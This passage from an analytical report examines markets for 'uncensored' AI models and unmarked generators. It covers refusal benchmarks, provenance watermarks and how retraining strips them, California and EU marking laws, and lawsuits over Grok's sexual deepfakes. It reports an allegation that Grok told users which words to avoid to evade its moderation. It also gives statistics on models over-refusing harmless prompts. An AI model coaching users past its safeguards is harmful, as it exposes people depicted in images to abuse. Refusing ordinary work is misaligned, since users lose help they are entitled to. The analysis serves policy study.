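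Sellers pitch permissive models to businesses as a way to gain control. In FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, the makers of the model, which Venice.ai commissioned, say they wanted "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B". They also complain that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini change versions and instructions as they wish, which can break a customer's software. The complaint is fair, but an unaltered open-weight model would solve the problem, as it would for the hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA.

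Privacy is another common promise. OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025) advertises the same model as having "no server-side storage or filtering". The lack of filtering is a missing safeguard. Without storage, no record remains of what the customer asked, which would reassure both a therapist handling patients' notes and a scammer. According to Jack, Venice.ai records only a customer's email and IP address and can't see conversations. If so, it also can't detect customers who are running scams, whereas Anthropic reports detecting such customers.

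Customers can't easily check such promises, and sellers' descriptions are not always reliable. Jack writes that every model on Venice.ai is open-source, with weights that anyone can find online. But 10a Labs lists two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among those on offer. The two descriptions may date from different times. Still, a customer who chose a proprietary model would presumably have to trust another company's record-keeping as well as Venice.ai's.

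Other sellers emphasise professional use. Featherless AI's listing mentions red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses with the owner's permission. Atlas Cloud's *Best Uncensored AI Models in 2026* (2026) lists malware analysis, medical case studies, adult content and dark fiction, and claims that mainstream AI blocks all of them. This is exaggerated, since proprietary models handle a large share of role-play.

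The security competition that Campbell and colleagues studied shows that some professionals need fewer refusals. But a seller can easily call a product a red-teaming tool without checking who is buying it. Some AI companies check before they give security workers wider access. If the reported resale prices of up to $600 are real, these checks keep out at least some criminals, who would otherwise have no reason to pay so much.

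### Testing a claim about refusals

A buyer can test a claim about refusals much more easily than one about privacy. Venice.ai's free plan allows ten text prompts a day, and anyone with a suitable computer can try a downloaded model. If a model answers all ten prompts, its overall refusal rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, but most buyers only need to know whether it will answer their own requests.

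An "uncensored" service may add no filter of its own but still offer models trained to refuse some requests, which disappoints some users. One Venice.ai user complained online that a model had refused a request because of offensive language, and concluded that the company was lying about censorship and might be lying about spying too. Another user replied that Venice.ai only ran the models and had no influence over how their developers trained them. Jack's article has a similar caveat, that each model comes with its publisher's "own rules and boundaries".

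A published number looks more exact than a slogan. OpenRouter's announcement gives a refusal rate of 2.2% for Venice.ai's model, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. The announcement doesn't list the questions or identify the version of Claude, so a reader can't repeat the comparison from it.

A refusal rate depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a seller can make rivals look worse by choosing prompts they usually refuse. On a benchmark from Nous Research, GPT-4o mini scored under 17%, which implies that it refused roughly 83% of the prompts. In Pasch's data from ordinary users, only 2.7% of answers were ethical refusals.

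The instructions that accompany a prompt also affect how often models refuse. *RefusalBench*, the biology benchmark, tested four alternative instructions on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Half of the 18 leading models in that study sometimes hedged but still helped with the riskier prompts. A simple count of refusals would miss these hedged answers, which a buyer might find either adequate or useless.

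### Public rankings of willingness

Independent rankings could be more credible than a seller's own figures. The best-known is the Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard on Hugging Face, whose creator uses the name DontPlanToEnd. An earlier version had about 65 questions on five subjects that models often refuse to discuss, including uncomfortable statistics, offensive jokes and political controversies. The main score combined accuracy with willingness to answer. A separate willingness score out of 10 measured how far the tester could push a model before it disobeyed, refused or added an ethical disclaimer.

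The two scores can differ. One model might know a lot of sensitive facts but refuse to turn them into something dangerous. Another might answer correctly but lose willingness points for adding a paragraph on why the question was immoral.

DontPlanToEnd keeps the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but this stops outsiders from checking the scores. In the discussion thread *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, one user objected that a model with a perfect 10 refused more in their own tests than one with 8.5. Another noticed that all the willingness scores were multiples of 10/11 and inferred that they came from only 11 questions.

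If that is right, one question separates a 10 from a 9.1. A standard calculation gives a 95% range for the pass rate of 74% to 100% for a model that passes all 11 questions, and 62% to 98% for one that passes ten. DontPlanToEnd didn't see the need for such ranges, because every model gets the same questions under nearly fixed settings. That reasoning only covers those 11 questions, and buyers want to know how a model will treat other requests. DontPlanToEnd agreed that more questions would help, and planned to test willingness with and without an instruction to be uncensored.

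People who build on the leaderboard can give willingness even more weight. *UGI Index* combines its scores as follows:

index = (3 × UGI score + 2 × natural intelligence + writing) × willingness

Suppose a model scores 30 on each of the first three measures and 4 on willingness, for an index of 720. Doubling its natural intelligence score would raise the index to 960, while doubling its willingness score would raise it to 1,440. The index's creator calls it a personal rule of thumb and wants the top models to be "OBEDIENT to the user".

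Olga explains in *UGI Leaderboard on LLM Explorer* that a catalogue of language models added the UGI leaderboard after its operators noticed more searches for "uncensored models".

### Nous Research's benchmark

Nous Research's benchmark is also called RefusalBench, but it is unrelated to the biology one and mostly rewards the opposite behaviour. The company wrote 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which answers were refusals (*Hermes 4 Technical Report*, 2025). A model scores by answering in 29 of the categories. Although Nous advertises neutrality, it rewards refusals in the other three, which cover harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

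Hermes 4 scored highest on the benchmark with 57.1%, ahead of Grok 4 with 51.3% and GPT-5 with 11.3%. VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* introduced the result with "perhaps most notably", so the benchmark also brought publicity.

LM Studio's description of *hermes-4.3-36b* lists a score of 74.6% for a later model, against a "previous best" of 59.5%. But the technical report lists 74.3% for a smaller Hermes 4 model, so the real improvement was 0.3 points. The description also calls the score the percentage of questions answered, which isn't quite right because refusals in three categories raise it.

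These errors are easy to find because Nous Research publishes its results in detail. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* announces the release of every response and its score for the later model. That makes the claim more credible than an unexplained percentage, although rivals can train on published prompts more easily than on DontPlanToEnd's secret ones.

### Willingness and quality

A model that rarely refuses can still give bad answers. The technical report also includes SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The scores below are percentages for models in reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering.

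| Model | Nous Research's RefusalBench | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 25.8 | 61.4 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 17.9 | 50.5 |
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 5.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 22.0 | 71.8 |

The number in each Hermes model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The smallest Hermes model is the most willing to answer and the worst at factual questions, getting about one in 18 right. Small models generally know fewer facts, so this doesn't show that willingness makes a model ignorant. But a buyer who chose by refusal score alone would pick that model. DeepSeek R1 refuses far more often and is much better at programming.

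Sellers know that buyers worry about quality. Featherless AI's listing gives a KL divergence of 0.0004 between the altered model and the model it was made from. KL divergence measures how far apart two models' predictions are, and zero means the predictions are identical. The figure presumably comes from harmless prompts, because a model that has stopped refusing must respond very differently to harmful ones. It is evidence that the model hasn't become worse at ordinary tasks, but it doesn't show whether its answers to questions it used to refuse are true.

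### Permissiveness that nobody advertises

A product can also be permissive without any signal from the seller. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the consumer websites of ChatGPT and Gemini with their programming interfaces, which developers use to build their own products. During one week in October 2025, they sent each 100 sensitive statements on topics such as religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, violence and drugs. Human and AI judges decided which of the two answers was more moderated, meaning it held back more or carried more warnings.

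| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: developer interface more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: developer interface more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three rows show a difference in the same direction, but the human judges saw very few differences. If neither Gemini interface were stricter, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 would occur about three-quarters of the time. A split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only Claude Haiku's judgments showed a clear gap for both products, and they matched the human judges' on just 14% of the ChatGPT comparisons.

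Lipphardt and colleagues also used a classifier that judged each answer separately. It labelled 82% of website answers and 58% of developer interface answers as moderated, but ChatGPT accounts for the whole difference. Gemini's answers were labelled as moderated less often on the website (78%) than through the developer interface (89%). The study therefore suggests that ChatGPT's answers are moderated more often on the website, but it is weak evidence that the same is true of Gemini's.

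Lipphardt and colleagues report that neither company tells users about different rules for the two interfaces. A gap could be harmless, because a consumer website has to suit every visitor, whereas a developer may be building a specialised product and is often expected to add safeguards. The two interfaces may also use different settings for other reasons, since ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the developer interface.

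A developer may not add the safeguards, as happened with the outside app that still used Grok to undress women after Grok's own app had stopped. In cases like this, customers learn about the missing safeguard by trying the product or hearing from other users, and there may be no advert for a court or payment firm to point to.

### How scores turn safeguards into a contest

Once a public score exists, sellers can compete on it. In Hugging Face's *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, the makers of an altered model claim "lower refusal rates than other models in its class". Makers who want to prove such claims need an independent rating. Hugging Face's *DontPlanToEnd*, the profile page of the UGI leaderboard's creator, shows a recent request to rate the third version of an altered Gemma model.

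This competition can push sellers further than most customers want. A model may at first move up the rankings by answering harmless questions that other models refuse. Once the leading models answer those, a seller can only move up by removing the remaining refusals, which are likely to concern the most harmful requests. One user in the UGI discussion proposed adding a nastier question whenever the least restricted model answers the nastiest one in the test, which would keep the contest going indefinitely.

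A safety score can reward the opposite. *Alignment Leaderboard* tests 37 behaviours, and refusing harmful requests counts in a model's favour. But a score that only counted refusals would reward a model for refusing everything. The biology benchmark avoids this problem with a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The benchmark's public ranking, also called *RefusalBench*, calculates J from 15 clearly dangerous prompts and 47 harmless ones, each tried five times. It also tests "dual-use" prompts about toxins and tightly regulated pathogens, whose answers could be used for medicine or for an attack. The last column below shows J recalculated with these prompts in place of the clearly dangerous ones.

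| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J | J with dual-use prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses the most requests and Mistral Large 3 refuses among the fewest, but both score close to zero on J. To raise those scores, Kimi's developer would have to make it answer more harmless questions, and Mistral AI would have to make its model refuse dangerous ones. A developer competing on J could therefore attract biologists who are tired of pointless refusals without offering help to someone planning an attack.

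The ranking still depends on which requests count as dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks near the top if only the clearest cases count, but falls well behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 if models should also refuse dual-use research. Someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on a treatment, so a high refusal rate on those prompts isn't necessarily good.

Publishing safety scores also has a drawback, because people looking for a permissive model can use the ranking to find the lowest-scoring ones. They can find Mistral Large 3 this way, even though its name doesn't include "uncensored".

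## Image, audio and video generators without provenance marks

Customers quickly find out whether a model refuses their requests, but they may never notice whether an image generator marks its output. The appeal of a generator without marks depends largely on the kind of mark it leaves out, because some marks spoil the picture and others are invisible.

### Labels, metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a logo or caption on a picture or video, and an audio recording can carry a spoken notice instead. People can understand both without special software, but anyone who can edit the file can usually remove them.

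Signed metadata is a record, attached to the file, of details such as the generator's name and the time of creation. The company behind the generator signs the record with a secret key, and other people's software can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the record or the content. But the signature can't stop someone from removing the whole record. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites drop metadata when users upload a picture.

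A hidden watermark is a pattern of slight changes to the pixels or the sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot that would lose the metadata. But usually only the watermark's designer has a detector, so a social network may need a different tool for each generator.

*SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes watermarking as "in its infancy" and warns that screenshots, compression and editing programs can strip marks relatively easily. That warning is too broad for the better invisible watermarks, which are designed to withstand ordinary compression, although deliberate removal is much harder to resist. The committee also notes that people can add an AI mark to a genuine photograph to make it look fake. A mark is therefore good but not conclusive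 evidence that AI made something, and a missing mark is very weak evidence that AI did not.

### Why marks are optional with open weights

The operator of a hosted generator can mark each picture before sending it to the customer, so the customer never has an unmarked copy. With an open-weight model, generation and marking both happen on the user's computer. Marking is usually a separate step in the software around the model, and the user can choose software that omits it.

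Marks can also disappear by accident. This happens when someone repackaging a model converts the weights and publishes them without the original software, which contained the marking step.

Training the mark into the weights would avoid this. Stable Signature, a 2023 method from Meta and the French institute Inria, trains the last stage of an image generator to put a hidden watermark in every picture. The watermark survived heavy cropping in tests by its developers, but another team showed in 2024 that further training could remove it with little loss of picture quality. Later methods face the same difficulty, because anyone who has the weights can keep training them. A built-in mark could still label the output of people who use a model without altering it, including those who download a repackaged copy.

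### Who wants unmarked output

The evidence on demand for unmarked output is thin, and most of it concerns visible labels. When Google launched its Nano Banana Pro image generator in November 2025, it kept a visible mark on free users' pictures but removed it for subscribers to its most expensive plan, saying that professionals need a clean image. All the pictures still carried a hidden watermark. Websites offering to erase the visible mark from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2 appeared within about a week of the model's release in autumn 2025. These examples suggest that companies and website owners expected demand, but they do not show how many customers there were or why they wanted clean files.

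A visible label could drive away more customers than refusals do, because it affects every picture, not only risky requests. In the earlier two-provider example, a refusal lowered the strict provider's appeal by 3 points. If neither provider refuses anything, but the stronger one labels every picture and customers mind a label a third as much as a refusal, the weaker provider's share rises from 27% to 50%. If the stronger provider instead uses a hidden watermark that lowers its appeal by 0.1 points, the weaker provider's share rises only to 29%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might remove the label for paying customers and keep the watermark.

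Someone making an advert or a birthday card usually wants a picture without a logo, and a hidden mark doesn't get in the way. People who want to deceive others also need to remove any hidden mark that a platform might detect. A paid plan that removes only the visible label is therefore mainly evidence that customers want clean pictures. A service that removes hidden marks would be better evidence of a wish to deceive, although some customers might only want to protect their privacy, since metadata can contain personal information.

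People can have other innocent reasons for not wanting a hidden mark. Disability Rights California told the committee that some people who cannot speak use AI voices in everyday conversation. A mark on their speech could suggest that AI had generated their words as well as their voice, and could reveal a disability to strangers.

Download counts can't separate these motives either. Hawkins and colleagues studied celebrity models, which people presumably chose for the likeness and may have downloaded without thinking about provenance marks.

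A generator that doesn't mark its output becomes more useful to deceivers as other generators adopt marks. Suppose half the videos in a feed are AI-made and viewers can't tell which. If no generator uses marks, an unmarked video has a 50% chance of being AI-made. If generators mark 80% of AI videos and the platform shows every mark, the chance falls to about 17%. If they mark 95%, it falls to about 5%. Viewers then have good reason to trust unmarked videos, so the few unmarked fakes become more convincing.

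### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, took effect on 2 August 2026. Its original duties applied to generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers had to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and give users the option of a visible one (Mayer Brown, *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law*, 2025). They also had to offer a free detection tool. Two weeks after the law took effect, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that such tools were missing.

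SB 1000 amended the Act on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. It removed the million-user threshold and the duty to offer visible marks. The Act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generator that the public in California can use, according to the enacted text on CalMatters (2026). A hobbyist who publishes a small video model can therefore have the same basic duty as a large company. The Act imposes no marking duty on text models.

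Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels encourage people to assume that anything without a label is real. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise welcomed much of the bill, objected that visible marks are the easiest way for consumers to tell where content came from. Becker's concern is reasonable, but it also applies to hidden marks once platforms display them. Removing the visible option also makes viewers depend more on platforms and detection tools.

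The hidden mark must identify the provider, the generator and its version, and the time of creation. It must also include a unique identifier and show whether the generator created or altered the content. Minor changes such as cropping or adjusting the colour don't require a mark. Providers still have to offer a free tool for checking marks, but Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that they can now direct users to a suitable third-party tool. This makes compliance much cheaper for small developers. Generators designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029, but providers who falsely claim this exemption face a $50,000 penalty.

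The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", which is hard to achieve for open-weight models because users can replace the software or retrain the weights. But the whole marking duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". On the most natural reading, a developer must do what is possible, even if a skilled user could remove the mark. On a stricter reading, hardly any open-weight image generator could comply. Neither reading excuses a developer who adds no mark at all, since attaching metadata is clearly feasible.

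Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and for providers each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that ignores the law for a year could owe about $1.8 million. The state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, and they recover their legal costs from the defendant if they win.

### What hosts must do from January 2027

AB 853, an earlier amendment from 2025, covers sites that offer model weights or source code for download. From 1 January 2027, these hosts may not "knowingly make available" a generator that does not place the required marks (AGORA, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, 2025). The duty applies to hosts of any size, including a university's download page as well as Hugging Face. SB 1000 left this duty unchanged but greatly increased its reach, because hosts now have to consider generators from small developers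 as well as those with more than a million users.

The Act doesn't define "knowingly". A host that ignores a credible complaint with test results would probably be acting knowingly, but one that has never examined a particular model probably would not, unless a court decided that it had deliberately avoided finding out. An early version of the host duty did not include the word, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). Legislators evidently decided not to hold hosts responsible for models they didn't know were unmarked.

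This gives hosts a reason to act on complaints but not to look for unmarked models. It also affects how sellers advertise, because a "no watermark" listing may attract customers but makes it easier to prove that a host that reviewed it knew the mark was missing.

Hosts also face less financial pressure than providers. The clause that counts each day as a separate violation names providers, large platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices, but not hosts. If a court counted one violation for each unmarked model, a host would owe $5,000, plus legal costs, for ignoring a complaint about one model and $5 million for ignoring complaints about 1,000.

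It isn't clear how hosts will comply. In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to SB 1000, but its statement did not describe how it would check the models it hosts. The draft at that time would have required developers to revoke the licence of anyone who broke the marking rules. GitHub said this was incompatible with open-source licences because they are meant to be irrevocable. Kühn (2026) replied that GitHub had misunderstood how such licences work, and that the AI systems in question were not free and open-source software.

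The final law partly resolves the dispute. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has altered a generator so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to either end the licence or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the generator or stop using and distributing it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the developer must tell the Attorney General. Developers don't have to monitor what licensees do.

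An earlier draft of AB 853 would also have banned tools made mainly to remove hidden marks, but legislators dropped the ban. The Act requires the original developer to make a mark hard to remove, but it does not separately ban selling a tool that removes it.

From 1 January 2027, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) requires social networks and similar services with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance marks that follow common standards and show them to users. These services also may not knowingly strip the marks. But they can only show marks that are present, so a video from a generator that adds none can appear without any notice.

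### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who make AI systems available, to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Deployers, who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest, with some exceptions. The EU therefore still requires visible or audible notices in some cases, whereas California now relies on hidden marks.

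These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply, and Reed Smith, another law firm, specifies that this extension was for the providers' marking duty. That deadline has passed, so older generators must now comply too.

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for meeting these duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day still expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version drops some of the first draft's prescriptions but gives more detail on technical requirements and visible labels.

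Open-source systems are exempt from much of the AI Act, but not from Article 50. According to GitHub, open-source developers can do their part under the code by describing good practice to downstream users in a model's documentation. GitHub was citing the code to argue for looser rules in California, so it had a reason to emphasise this. If its account is right, developers whose models others build into products need to do little to follow the code.

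A file of weights may also fall outside the marking duty. Under the AI Act, a model is one component of an AI system and needs others, such as a user interface, to become one. The Act defines supplying a system as doing so in the course of a commercial activity, even if the system is free. A company that offers a free video app is clearly a provider, but a hobbyist who uploads only the weights may not be.

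### An unmarked video model and its copy

Suppose that in January 2027 a small developer uploads a video model that adds no provenance marks, and a repackager publishes a converted copy on the same host.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Bound if the public in California can use the model | Bound if the upload counts as supplying a system commercially |
| Repackager | Bound if converting the model counts as producing a generator | Bound if it supplies a system commercially under its own name |
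| Host | May not knowingly offer either version | Article 50 has no similar duty |
| Someone who posts a deepfake made with the copy | No marking duty | Must disclose it, unless the use is personal and non-professional |

In California, the developer would have been exempt before SB 1000 but now has to add a mark. The repackager's position is less clear. Changing the format of someone else's model might not count as producing a generator, and the 72-hour procedure covers licensees who alter a model "such that it no longer complies". This model never complied, so a faithful copy doesn't fit that description. A repackager who removed a working mark would fit it much better, if the developer knew about the change and could identify who made it.

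The host is therefore the most practical target for a complaint about the copy. A complaint that names only the original may not prove that the host knew about the copy, but many repackagers link to the model they converted, which makes it harder for the host to claim ignorance. A complaint should list every version the complainant can find. The host can then comply by deleting both the original and the copy, although other copies may stay online on hosts outside California's jurisdiction.

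Leaving out the mark no longer pays for a developer whom California can identify and sue. Suppose adding it would cost $2,000 in work and lost users. Thirty days of violations would cost $150,000, so even a chance of about 1.3% of having to pay should deter the developer. If the developer has only $20,000, the chance needs to be 10%, which is less likely but still possible. The penalties would do little to deter a pseudonymous developer abroad.

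The EU's fines are much weaker against small companies. The maximum for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small companies face the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €100,000 could be fined at most €3,000. If leaving out the mark saved it €2,000, a fine alone would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 67%. Regulators can also order a company to correct or withdraw a product, which may matter more to a business that depends on European customers.

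Adding a mark would mean extra work for the repackager on someone else's model, often for no pay, so copying the model unchanged will usually remain the easiest choice unless the host insists on a mark. The host loses very little by deleting one obscure model after a complaint, but if it deleted a popular generator with many copies, it could lose users and have to track down every version.

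## Whether liability can reverse the incentive

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok. According to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026), both accuse Grok's owner, SpaceX, of misleading consumers about safety while promoting a "spicy mode" that could turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image. Musk's rocket company bought Grok's developer, xAI, in February and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

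Both states allege a commercial motive. Virginia's complaint, quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), alleges that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push "its lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". Virginia also says that limiting image requests to subscribers in January didn't stop the images but let the company profit from them. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Oregon's attorney general says the lack of safety measures was "considered a feature, not a bug".

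No court has ruled on these allegations. They fit the earlier market example, in which the weaker provider gains most by refusing less, but that doesn't make them true. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* offers some support by quoting a filing in which SpaceX warned investors about modes designed for "less reserved or irreverent outputs". The company knew that the modes carried a risk and kept offering them, but the warning doesn't show that it wanted images of people who hadn't consented.

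SpaceX blames the users. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the company says that they broke its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it promptly tightened its protections. Virginia alleges that its investigators found the moderation inconsistent and that Grok itself advised users which words to avoid, which would mean that users could get round the safeguards without much effort.

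### Claims by victims and against users

SpaceX also faces more than a dozen suits from people who say Grok generated sexual images of them. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes a proposed class action on behalf of women, which alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California federal judge has refused to pause that case or move it to Texas. The ruling doesn't address the merits of the claims.

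The plaintiffs in another class action were children in the original photographs. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), says that xAI advertised "Spicy Mode" as a benefit for paying customers and earned more by licensing Grok to outside apps. One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 images of her. According to the complaint quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), he chose Grok "because the platform was less restrictive than other AI models". If the evidence supports this, it will be an unusually direct example of a missing safeguard attracting a customer.

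In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this is believed to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over output from the company's own system. xAI wants the man to cover what it may owe his victims, and relies partly on an indemnity clause in its terms of service.

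If users could always reimburse the company, it would have little financial reason to add a consent check. But few individuals could pay damages owed to many victims, and someone in prison probably couldn't pay at all. Suing a user may still discourage others, but it doesn't replace a claim against the company.

### Deceptive marketing

Consumer protection law lets a state sue over a false promise without tracing every harmful image to the person who requested it. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* says the company falsely reassured Virginians that their images would be safe on X. On this theory, the company also misled people who posted ordinary photographs and never used Grok. Baltimore made a similar argument in March, objecting to xAI's promotion of Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal,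 2026).

A seller can avoid liability for misleading customers by changing what it promises. A service that advertises "no refusals" and then refuses nothing hasn't misled its customers, however much harm it does to others.

Oregon's complaint goes further than Virginia's. Oregon also accuses the companies of failing to disclose known defects, and argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was "unconscionable" in itself (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If the court accepts that last claim, a seller in Oregon could be liable for a missing safeguard even if it had never said anything about safety.

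### Defective design

A design claim concerns the product itself, and in many US states the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. Safeguards on competing products are useful evidence of such a design. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025) points out that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had filters against sexual images, although determined users could get past them. An imperfect filter can still be a reasonable alternative if it stops most casual abuse.

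The plaintiff also has to persuade the court that an AI model is a product. Futurism describes a ruling that let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI after her son's death. The judge said the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. This early ruling decided whether the case could proceed, and other plaintiffs have failed at the same stage. The law firm Dechert describes a 2025 decision that dismissed parents' claims against YouTube and TikTok because the parents had not clearly identified a product or a design defect. The judge also held that product liability law does not cover content moderation.

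Plaintiffs suing over an image tool can describe the defect precisely, since the tool digitally undresses real people and competing tools usually refuse to. A claim over a permissive text model is harder to prove. The victim of a phishing email would have to identify the model that wrote it and show that a better-designed model would have refused the request without blocking ordinary business emails. The scammer could also have written the email by hand, so the missing safeguard may not have caused the loss.

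### Inducement after Cox v. Sony

A seller can also be liable for encouraging someone else's unlawful act. The leading US case is MGM v. Grokster (2005), about file-sharing software unrelated to Grok. The Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. The evidence of intent included the defendants' efforts to attract former users of Napster, which courts had already stopped from sharing copyrighted music. The defendants had also built no filter, and their advertising income grew with use of the software.

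Grokster looks much like a permissive AI product that tries to attract users whom other services have refused. But in a footnote, the Court said that failing to prevent infringement isn't enough by itself for liability if the product also has substantial lawful uses. The missing filter supported the case against Grokster only because other evidence also showed that the company intended to encourage infringement.

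In Cox v. Sony (2026), the Supreme Court made intent even more important. A jury had awarded music companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced them to infringe or tailored its service to infringement. Grokster's rule survives, but a plaintiff can no longer win by showing only that a company kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

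Both cases are about copyright, so they apply directly only to some AI misuse. Someone who took a selfie usually owns the copyright in it and might sue over an altered version, but someone photographed by a friend usually can't. For other wrongs, courts use the law of aiding and abetting, which is also hard to prove. In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that US gunmakers had aided gun trafficking by failing to control their dealers. Mexico had also pointed to guns whose design and marketing seemed to appeal to cartels, but the Court answered that many law-abiding people might like them too. A seller of "uncensored" text models could similarly argue that they appeal to novelists.

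The seller of a dedicated nudification tool would have more trouble with it. The tool's lawful uses are narrow, and a product name that refers to undressing people makes the seller's intent fairly plain.

### Section 230 when the model makes the content

Section 230, part of a US law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user uploads a fake nude to a social network, the network can usually rely on this protection. But the protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create, because the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it.

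When Grok alters a photograph, the user supplies the original and the request, and Grok produces the new picture. The most natural conclusion is that the company operating Grok helped create the new picture. A defendant could reply that the user made all the important choices and the model only followed instructions. That reply is weaker when the request is short and the model has to invent a body. The Supreme Court hasn't yet decided the question.

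Even if the user counts as the only creator, a plaintiff may be able to sue over the product's design. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026) reports that a judge let the state's case go ahead because it concerned how the app's features "are designed to facilitate known harm", not particular content. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner expects Section 230 to matter less in AI cases than in social media cases. It also notes that Meta plans to appeal its loss in a social media trial, so higher courts may still limit design claims.

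Section 230 could protect hosts better than developers. A model file on Hugging Face is plausibly information that someone else provided. A company that runs the model for paying customers has a weaker claim to protection, because its own computers produce each answer. The protection doesn't extend to federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

### Why sellers may go quiet

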